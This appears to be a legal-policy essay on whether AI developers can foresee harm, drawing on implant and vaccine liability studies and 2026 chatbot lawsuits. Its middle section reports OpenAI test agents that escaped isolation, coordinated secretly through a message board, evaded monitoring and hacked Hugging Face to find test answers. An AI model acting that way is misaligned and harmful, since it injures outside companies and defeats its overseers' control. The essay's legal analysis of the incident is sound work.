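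Based on the averages in the paper, implant patenting still rose, from about 0.65 patents per category per year to 0.98, while patenting in the other categories rose from about 1.17 to 2.06. The 36 per cent figure assumes that implant categories would otherwise have gained as many patents as the others. If we assume the same percentage growth instead, the shortfall is only about 15 per cent. Galasso and Luo also report a large decline in models based on percentage changes, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

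The decline affected companies of every size. Relative to each group's average, patenting fell by about 21 per cent at companies with fewer than five patents and 38 per cent at those with more than 40. It fell by only 18 per cent at the six largest companies, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance or buy materials abroad. The number of most-cited patents, a rough measure of valuable inventions, also fell by about a quarter. But patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont. This fits the model, in which lawsuits against suppliers reduce innovation by their customers.

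The loss of suppliers was probably an important cause of the decline in implant patenting, though not necessarily the only one. The lawsuits may also have frightened patients and implant makers directly, since the decline began in 1990 and the largest suppliers did not leave until 1992 and 1993. Galasso and Luo's best evidence that suppliers mattered is a comparison with foreign companies. Those that sold implants in the United States faced the same courts and the same nervous patients, but had easier access to foreign materials. Implant patenting fell by about 0.34 more patents per category per year among American companies than among foreign ones. There was also no clear drop in the number of implant operations.

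### What a count of patents leaves out

A patent shows that something was invented, but not that it reached patients or helped them. Galasso and Luo therefore also counted applications to the FDA to sell high-risk devices. In their preferred comparison, applications for implants fell by about 50 per cent relative to other devices. Applications are closer than patents to what patients experience, but they still do not measure safety. Vitek's own implant was new, FDA-approved and popular with surgeons, so it would have counted as progress by this measure.

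Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits to patients, hospitals and manufacturers, and possibly $11.9 billion. Those figures cover only four types of implant, including pacemakers and artificial hips, and rely on data from a later period. They also leave out most of the benefit of avoiding devices that would have failed. The study is good evidence that liability reduced innovation, but it does not show whether patients were worse off overall.

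### The law that protected suppliers

In August 1998, Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. A supplier of raw materials or parts for an implant is now generally liable to patients only if it also made or sold the implant, or if the material did not meet the agreed specifications. It can also ask a court to dismiss the case early. This matters because, according to *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (Clinton, 1998), suppliers had never been found liable but still feared the cost of defending themselves.

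Congress excluded claims over silicone gel breast implants from the Act. It also tried to stop implant manufacturers from using the protection for suppliers to avoid liability. If a supplier and a manufacturer have the same owner, and the manufacturer cannot pay, a court may treat the supplier as the manufacturer.

Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting by American companies had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not exceed that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. The Act may not fully explain the recovery, since implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better guarantees. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

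The Act resembles Japan's nuclear law in directing claims towards one company, but it did not require that company to carry insurance. It therefore protected innovation partly by leaving patients with the risk of going uncompensated. If an implant manufacturer went bankrupt, as Vitek did, its patients could no longer sue the supplier of its materials, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. Most of Vitek's patients gained little from suing DuPont, but a supplier that shared the blame might now escape liability too.

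### Childhood vaccines and the no-fault fund

Congress had handled a similar problem differently in the 1980s. Parents were suing the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage. Later research mostly failed to support that claim. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), there were nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle (the company in the New Jersey antibiotic case), estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

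The price of a dose of the vaccine rose from well under a dollar in the early 1980s to about $11 in 1986, of which about $8 was for liability. That year Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up a no-fault fund. Families must claim from the fund before they can sue. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and if a listed injury appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000.

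A family can refuse the fund's offer and sue, but it cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz*. What the manufacturer could have foreseen about its design is therefore largely irrelevant, but the child can still receive compensation.

In the early 1990s, a dose still cost around $10, although nearly half of that was a tax to pay for the fund. The market remained small, and decades later Sanofi and GSK were the main suppliers of the vaccine's successors in the United States. The fund kept vaccines available and also paid victims, which the implant law did not attempt to do. But the tax is the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines against the same diseases, so it gives manufacturers little reason to improve safety.

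There is some evidence that the fund encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three changes in vaccine policy, including the fund, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two changes increased demand for vaccines, so the figure does not isolate the effect of reducing liability.

### Evidence that liability can encourage innovation

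Liability can also lead companies to invent safer products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low to moderate costs, companies with more liability did more research and introduced more new products, but at very high costs the relationship reversed. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15 per cent.

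This pattern fits the worked example, in which expected damages led a solvent developer to pay for testing but also to withhold a useful model. However, Viscusi and Moore compared different companies at one time. Companies that did more research may have made newer products that were more expensive to insure, in which case liability did not cause the research.

Changes in state law provide a better test of whether liability holds back innovation. In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell significantly after states made it harder to win large awards against doctors. It should have risen if liability had been holding back innovation. The likely reason for the fall is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less need of devices that prevent injuries.

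*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over a device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type in a given year. Applications from competitors making that type of device also fell, by about half as much. Applications for other types of device did not show this decline, and those for the affected type recovered around two years after the litigation ended.

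The companies did not reduce their patenting during these lawsuits, and more of their patents concerned safety. Devices they introduced during or after the litigation also had fewer reported deaths and injuries. This last finding is only suggestive, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. Even so, they conclude that American product liability does not generally do much to discourage investment in innovation.

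The delay may still be harmful, since these lawsuits last about seven years on average. Companies may postpone a safer design because the victims' lawyers could use it as evidence that the old one was defective. Ben-Shahar describes a similar problem with recalls, and an AI developer might also hesitate to fix a model while families are suing over it.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

DuPont's position resembles that of an AI developer whose customers put its model to risky uses. Suppose a start-up pays $20,000 a year for access to a model and uses it in software that recommends insulin doses. If the developer might have to spend millions defending lawsuits over the software, it has good reason to refuse the customer, even if patients would benefit. The start-up could not credibly promise to cover those costs. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI is prone to this problem because its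 risks are hard to predict and many useful inventions may come from small companies.

But DuPont sold an ordinary material and had no part in designing the implant. An AI developer trains the behaviour its customers rely on, and can often monitor the model and change it after release. Congress protected suppliers of implant materials largely because they did not design or test the finished device. That reasoning would protect an AI developer if the start-up had written the wrong dose table, but not if the error came from a hidden flaw in the model. A specification also offers an AI developer less protection, because nobody can fully specify how a general-purpose model should behave.

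AI developers may also have more to lose by leaving a market. DuPont earned very little from supplying implant makers, whereas medicine, finance and software are potentially large markets for a frontier developer. The developer would be more likely to raise its prices, demand insurance or restrict particular uses than to leave. It would probably refuse outright mainly when a risky group of customers brings in very little money.

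The DuPont evidence also gives only limited support to the case against strict liability. Suppliers came to expect more lawsuits and higher legal costs, but the legal rules for them did not become strict in 1990. DuPont had strong defences and left anyway, so keeping the foreseeability defence would not necessarily prevent a similar withdrawal from AI. A clear rule that held one company liable, even strictly, and let courts quickly dismiss claims against the others might do more to keep suppliers in the market.

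The implant lawsuits also arose from many separate injuries. A law that applied only to catastrophic harm would not expose a developer to hundreds of suits over ordinary accidents. Its effect on innovation would depend on how large and likely the developer thought a catastrophe was, which we can't learn from the implant or vaccine cases.

One result from the 2024 study bears on Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from disclosing dangers. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of some devices report malfunctions and injuries to a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million such reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but the number of hidden reports made no difference. A company that expects public reports to attract lawsuits has a reason to keep them private. A regulator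 could require AI developers to report incidents confidentially, but victims might then never learn what had injured them.

None of these studies measured innovation in AI, and Galasso and Luo note that most of the large-sample evidence comes from a single industry. A study of AI would probably need a better measure than patents, because developers can keep their training methods secret. It could compare which models developers release and which customers they agree to serve before and after a change in the law.

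## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: could the developer have foreseen it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The losses were far from catastrophic. But OpenAI has published what its staff noticed beforehand and when, so the breach shows unusually clearly how the foreseeability defence would work for an AI developer.

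The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its released models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and mostly separate from one another. They got around both restrictions and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part.

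The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems.

### Lawsuits and investigations since the breach

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not want to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, his reasons were that his company has about 200 employees and had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with a leading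 developer. The worked example of a model release assumed that a developer always faces a lawsuit if it causes harm, but here the victim with the best claim preferred to negotiate.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, explains that LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. LASST accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's computer-access law, and says it had to divert staff to deal with the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI calls the suit without merit. No ruling had been reported by early November.

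LASST has to prove more about OpenAI's state of mind than a negligence plaintiff would. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness. Its central accusation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. A negligence plaintiff would only have to prove that OpenAI should have known this.

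California also passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still present evidence in their defence about what they could have foreseen.

Several states are investigating OpenAI over the breach. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), and 15 states have jointly demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served its own subpoena around the end of September, and its attorney general says that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Delaware's justice department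 was the latest to serve a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is looking into the whole industry (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*), and a Senate bill on AI harm also followed the breach.

### Two descriptions of one break-in

If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, OpenAI would have described exactly what happened. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave each other messages. Hundreds of them worked together, some adopting goals that others had suggested, to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. Most already had the answers they needed, and many continued because they misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them.

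CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI called the breach a first-of-its-kind incident. If a court accepts the detailed description, OpenAI has a decent argument that it could not have foreseen the breach, because an engineer in April might have worried about a model cheating on a test without imagining anything like this.

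Hugging Face would describe the same events simply as an AI agent with hacking ability going outside its limits and breaking into somebody's computers. OpenAI ran the test because it thought its models might be good at hacking. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, which suggests it had some idea of what they might do there. OpenAI could reply that it did so mainly to stop the agents from looking up the answers.

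Most courts require only the general nature of an injury to be foreseeable. This favours Hugging Face but leaves open how general the description should be. One sensible approach is to ask which harms would have justified the precaution that the developer failed to take. The Restatement similarly limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

If the missing precaution was stronger isolation, OpenAI had reason to provide it without foreseeing the message board, because it would have stopped one agent or 700, whichever company they were about to attack. But if the only missing precaution was a monitor for agents cooperating in secret, OpenAI would have needed some reason to expect secret cooperation, so the detailed description would be fairer.

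### How each warning makes the next harm easier to foresee

By the time of the breach, OpenAI had some reason to expect secret cooperation. The table lists the main warnings and disclosures, drawn from accounts by OpenAI, Axios and CBS News.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or disclosed | What became easier to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Agents escaping their isolation |
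| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but let the test continue | Agents sharing ways to break in |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, repair the system and resume testing | Agents defeating the repairs |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents attacking an outside company |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and calls the breach a "warning shot" | A similar attack by another developer's agents |
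| Late September | OpenAI discloses unexpected contact between its agents and several US government websites | Agents interfering with public bodies |

Only the first three rows count as notice for the Hugging Face breach itself, and none of them involved an attack on an outside company. OpenAI could therefore argue that it foresaw trouble only on its own network. This argument is weak, though, because agents that can hack and have already reached the internet need to do little more to attack an outside company.

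OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. Even if that is true, it would probably not help OpenAI in court, because American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

A better reply is that the warnings stand out only now. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but adds "with the benefit of hindsight". A jury would want to know how many similar alerts that spring had turned out to be harmless. Ignoring another alert looks careless after three false alarms, but is much easier to excuse after 3,000.

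The later rows matter for the next case, because a developer whose agents break into a company in 2027 can't say that nobody had heard of such a thing. One company's disclosures also become evidence against its rivals, much as Judge Becker thought that what one asbestos manufacturer knew could count against the rest. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, and OpenAI has warned that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

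But the disclosures only help with similar harms. They would do little for the families in the insulin case, where the model stayed within its limits but misread a form. They also further discourage developers from investigating, since future plaintiffs could use published near misses as evidence against them.

### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

Even if the harm was foreseeable, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless, for example in resuming testing after the incident of 5 July. To use invented figures, if waiting another two weeks would have cost $3 million and a break-in at another company would do $30 million of harm, then under Hand's formula waiting was worthwhile if it would have cut the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. On the evidence available in April, Hugging Face would have struggled to show a reduction that large. By July, agents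 had reached the internet without permission and had taken control of an internal system, so a jury could easily believe it.

Monitoring would probably have cost less than waiting for an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails it uses for released models would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had the tools but was not using them here. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST also complains that OpenAI failed to supervise the agents carefully once it had disabled the safeguards.

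OpenAI answers that it cannot find out what a model can do with the safeguards on. This is a good reason not to let a safeguard block the agents, but a monitor can alert a person without blocking anything. The jury should be more careful with some of OpenAI's other findings. The company analysed the agents' reasoning afterwards with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the investigation. Those monitors catch the behaviour now, but this does not show that OpenAI could have caught it in June.

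Causation would be simpler here than in the Fukushima cases. If OpenAI had kept the test switched off, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI might argue that a short pause would only have delayed the attack, because its staff did not yet understand what was wrong. It could also ask the court to reduce the damages because weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems contributed to the breach.

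### Abungu's answer: unpredictability as a design choice

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that developers largely cause the unpredictability of autonomous agents themselves, because they tend to choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand and predict. He calls these decisions "abstraction choices", a term that refers to how developers build their systems, not to how a court describes the harm. He thinks it unfair for a developer to give up predictability for performance and then use the unpredictability as a defence.

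Abungu's remedy concerns how courts describe harm, mainly when they decide whether the developer owed a duty of care. For example, a court would accept that autonomous agents could foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The plaintiff would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular chain of events. The court would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a careful developer could win. Abungu would keep the existing law on foreseeability where it already favours plaintiffs.

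The Hugging Face breach offers some support for the idea that developers cause the behaviour that surprises them. During training, OpenAI sometimes rewarded models that had exploited their surroundings to complete a task, and such exploits became more common. It also gave the agents problems that may have been unsolvable. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI decided what to reward and could have given the agents a better way to give up.

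However, these are specific choices about training and testing, which a court can already examine when it considers breach. Abungu's argument is about opacity in general, where it is weaker. If nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people can understand, the developer's only real choice was whether to build the model. Treating that choice as a reason for liability comes close to strict liability, which Abungu does not want.

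Abungu's reform might also change little in practice. California's Supreme Court already decides duty by broad categories. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a driver died when he hit a truck that had stopped beside a freeway. The court asked whether stopping there was the general kind of conduct that leads to collisions, and left the details of the accident to the jury. In a California injury case today, OpenAI would probably lose an argument that it owed no duty because the harm was unforeseeable. It would then make the same argument about foreseeability at breach and proximate cause, where Abungu keeps the detailed inquiry. He also limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face.

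### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan's proposal would give plaintiffs more help in proving breach. It would borrow product liability's malfunction doctrine, which applies, for example, when a new toaster explodes. In negligence, the doctrine would apply when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to behave as safely as people can legitimately expect. The case could then go to the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

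The breach fits this rule well, since a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime. It also shows why Ramakrishnan wants the rule in negligence law. OpenAI had not sold its research model to anyone, and he considers internal use outside the proper scope of product liability. Hugging Face might not need the rule, because OpenAI has published so much evidence, but it would matter more against a developer that kept quiet.

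An agent's misconduct may be much weaker evidence of a careless developer than an exploding toaster is of a careless manufacturer. Suppose agents break out in 8 per cent of big hacking tests at careless developers and in 4 per cent at careful ones. If a quarter of developers are careless and all developers run the same number of tests, a break-out raises the chance that its developer was careless from 25 to 40 per cent, so the developer is still more likely to have been careful. If careful developers had break-outs in only 1 per cent of their tests, the chance would be 73 per cent, and the rule would make good sense.

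Nobody has measured these rates. The similar incidents at other companies might mean that reasonable care does not prevent break-outs, or that the whole industry was careless, which would be no defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning, and Judge Hand did not accept the excuse that few others carried radios.

Ramakrishnan's rule would leave this question to jurors who know that the agents broke out. They could still find for the developer, but the hindsight experiments suggest that too few would.

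### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that users can do little to help foresee harm. People predict one another fairly well because they have similar bodies and experiences, and often the same culture. An AI system can sound human but behave in ways no human would. Developers could foresee more of this behaviour if they spent the time and money to study it, but Rane thinks they currently have the least incentive to do so, which is the paradox of her title. The New Jersey court similarly said that what anyone knows about a product depends partly on the industry's own research.

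Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could well harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions, for example by publishing a full analysis of how a model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative range of real uses. She also wants regulators to require safety tests and make developers publish the results. Courts could then decide who was responsible by asking what each party knew about the system and whether they acted responsibly on that knowledge.

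Her insistence on outside testers looks sensible given what happened after the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June, which matter most to a negligence claim, came before that week. OpenAI has described them itself, but a plaintiff would want an independent check.

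Yet the breach does not fit the paradox very well. OpenAI was looking for danger, because it needed to know which safeguards its models required before release. Its staff saw agents misbehave weeks before the attack, but they did not recognise how serious this was and let the testing continue. More testing might have produced more warnings, but staff might have misjudged those too. It would also have carried its own risk, because the attack came out of a test.

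Rane's presumptions would add little here. Her question of whether a developer acted responsibly on what it knew covers the decision to continue, but a court would ask much the same thing in an ordinary negligence case. The presumptions would be more useful against a developer that had never run the tests.

### Strict liability and the problem of economic loss

Hugging Face could try to avoid arguing about negligence by claiming that OpenAI's activity was abnormally dangerous. The activity must not be in common usage, which is hard for plaintiffs to show when millions of people use a model. It would be easier here because very few companies let hundreds of frontier agents practise hacking with their safeguards turned down. OpenAI had also kept control of the agents, unlike a manufacturer that has sold its product. OpenAI could answer that security testing is routine in the software industry,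 and the court would again have to choose between a broad and a narrow description, this time of the activity.

The other requirement, a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, is harder to meet. In its negligence claim, Hugging Face would argue that better isolation or monitoring would have prevented the break-in. Stronger evidence for that argument would make it harder to show that the activity is still highly dangerous when a developer is careful.

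In any case, the claim would fail because there was no physical harm. The Restatement uses this term for injury to people and damage to land or tangible property, and copying code and passwords is neither.

The negligence claim might fail for a similar reason. Hugging Face's losses were presumably the cost of investigating the attack, replacing passwords and securing its servers, and most courts reject negligence claims for purely economic loss. California's Supreme Court did so in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles had forced thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The court ruled against them even though a gas company could foresee such losses, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses could claim.

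Hugging Face has a better case than those shops, since the agents attacked it directly and a court could limit claims to companies whose systems the agents entered. Ramakrishnan would go further and change the rule so that developers owe a duty of care over economic and emotional injury that a model causes by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer. This would cover the break-in, but courts would still have to decide whether it covered, say, a start-up that lost a week's sales because Hugging Face had gone offline.

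The obstacle to recovering economic loss would not arise if people were physically injured. If agents in a later test shut down a hospital's computers and 40 patients died, for example, the families could use OpenAI's 2026 disclosures to show that developers knew their agents might break into other organisations. The developer might object that the earlier break-ins had caused only losses of money and data. But the harm from a break-in depends largely on whose computers the agents reach, and a developer that has seen its agents attack an unrelated company has little reason to assume that they would not attack a hospital.

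## Chatbot lawsuits: how developers and insurers have reacted to liability

Hugging Face chose not to sue, but bereaved families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024. Their cases concern individual deaths and injuries rather than catastrophes, but they are the main evidence of how AI companies and their insurers respond to lawsuits.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with the chatbot, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal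 thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026).

Garcia claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair trade practices. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

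The families in the insulin case could use that distinction to challenge the design of a model that can cancel any number of orders without a person's approval. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Garcia benefited from Florida's broad rule on foreseeability. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man's trenching machine struck an underground cable in an area that the power company had marked as safe. Florida's Supreme Court held that a company owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and left the details of the accident to the later question of proximate cause. Conway accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created such a risk. Garcia also alleged that people at Google had worried about this kind of chatbot before the founders left to start their company.

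The defendants could still have argued at trial that nobody could have foreseen this particular death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, so the defendants had a real chance of winning on that point. No jury will decide it, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and suits from other states. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settled cases.

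### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

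OpenAI's formal answer in November 2025 blamed the death partly on Adam's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms forbid minors to use the product without a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable. If the system recognised a crisis 100 times, OpenAI must have expected some users to be in crisis. Garcia's lawsuit, which had been public for about six months when Adam died, also made the danger easier to foresee.

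Seven more suits followed that November. In December, the estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, also sued. Soelberg had killed Adams and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one, but he refused on 13 April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

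Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encourages harm to other people is a different question from whether it encourages self-harm. The distinction also matters for foreseeability, because a company can more easily argue that it could not foresee injuries to people who never used its product. OpenAI could make that argument about Adams, who was killed through someone else's use of ChatGPT, and the diabetics in the insulin case would face it too.

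The state court has since combined the Adams suit with about a dozen others, and plaintiffs keep filing new ones. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

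OpenAI has used the foreseeability defence most directly in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman sued the company in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

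That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content, but did not tell the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan. The family of a wounded girl sued the month after the shooting. Because OpenAI already knew about the violent content, it has to argue that what it knew did not amount to a threat.

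California law already deals with a similar problem. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, far more than a therapist's few dozen patients. As with the alerts before the Hugging Face breach, a jury would need to know how many similar accounts had not led to harm.

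### Which product changes the lawsuits explain

Both companies have changed their chatbots since the first suit. The table sets the main changes beside the events that came just before them.

| Date | What had happened | What the company changed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds pop-ups with a suicide helpline and tighter filters for minors | The lawsuit and its publicity |
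| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s and plans parental controls | The lawsuits and their publicity |
| April 2025 | Users complain that ChatGPT flatters them | OpenAI withdraws an update to its GPT-4o model | The complaints |
| August to September 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI promises parental controls, then launches them | The lawsuit and its publicity |
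| October 2025 | OpenAI studies conversations about suicide and psychosis | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to respond better to distress | Its own findings, made more urgent by the Raines' lawsuit |
| October to November 2025 | Regulators ask questions, and two senators propose a ban on companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | Regulation and publicity |
| January 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission and the Senate have examined chatbots and children | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Regulation |
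| February 2026 | The press reports on the shooter's banned account | OpenAI becomes readier to contact the police | Publicity and pressure from Canada's government |

These judgments are based mostly on timing and on what the companies said. The Raine case is the clearest example of a quick response, since OpenAI published its plans for parental controls on the day the family sued. Its post mentioned recent "heartbreaking cases" but not the lawsuit. Even in this case, it is hard to separate the effect of the threat of damages from that of the embarrassing news coverage.

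Bad publicity alone can produce much the same changes as lawsuits, as a rough comparison with Meta suggests. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, and without a family's lawsuit over a death, Meta restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, and it announced parental controls in October. However, that publicity often comes from lawsuits, which also lead to regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports that the chatbot cases prompted California politicians to pass new safety bills.

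Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for banning open-ended chats for minors. The company gave up the activity altogether instead of adding a precaution, as economists predict when care cannot remove enough of the risk. It probably lost little revenue, since its chief executive said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. DuPont likewise gave up little revenue when it stopped selling a few cents' worth of Teflon to implant makers.

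When OpenAI announced its changes in October 2025, it disclosed that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Ramakrishnan fears that the threat of lawsuits discourages such disclosures, but OpenAI made this one while the Raines' suit was pending. The disclosure also helped its reputation, because the company announced at the same time that its new model handled these conversations better. OpenAI will now struggle to argue to any later jury that it could not foresee suicidal users.

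All of these precautions deal with dangers that a user, a journalist or a grieving family had already described. We would expect this if liability works by making companies aware of which harms they will have to pay for. The precautions are not evidence that liability makes companies search for failures nobody has thought of, like the cancelled insulin orders.

The reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic gave for pausing training in 2026 concerned safety, not liability from the lawsuits. When OpenAI paused training in September, the Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic announced its own pauses in an August post about improving alignment and security.

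### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself, on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing and staff costs. The lawsuits probably made its position worse, but losses of about $100 million a year would have put it in trouble without them.

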